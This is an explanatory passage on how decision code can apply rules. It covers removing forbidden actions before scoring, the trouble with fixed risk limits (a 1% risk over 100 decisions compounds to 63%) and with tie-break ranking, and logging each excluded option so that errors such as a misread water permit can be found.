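It is better for code to remove forbidden actions before it calculates any scores. This works well for rules about the action itself, such as requiring the patient's consent or a permit for the farmer, because someone can check whether the requirement is met. Rules about outcomes are harder to apply because almost every action has some chance of causing harm, so a ban on any risk could remove every option. The farmer could instead exclude any crop with more than a 1% chance of draining the well. But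 she would then treat risks of 0.9% and 1.1% very differently, and a limit that seems strict for one decision may be loose for many. Over 100 independent decisions that each carry a 1% risk of harm, the chance of causing harm at least once is 63%.

Ranking the options first by their chance of a breach, and using utility only to break ties, removes the need to choose a limit. But exact ties are rare, so a one-in-a-million difference in the chance of a breach would determine the choice, and the utilities would almost never affect it.

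Whichever method she uses, the record should list each option the code removed, the rule that option broke and the score it would otherwise have had. If the code removed avocados because the model misread the terms of a water permit, the farmer can find the mistake only if avocados still appear in the record.
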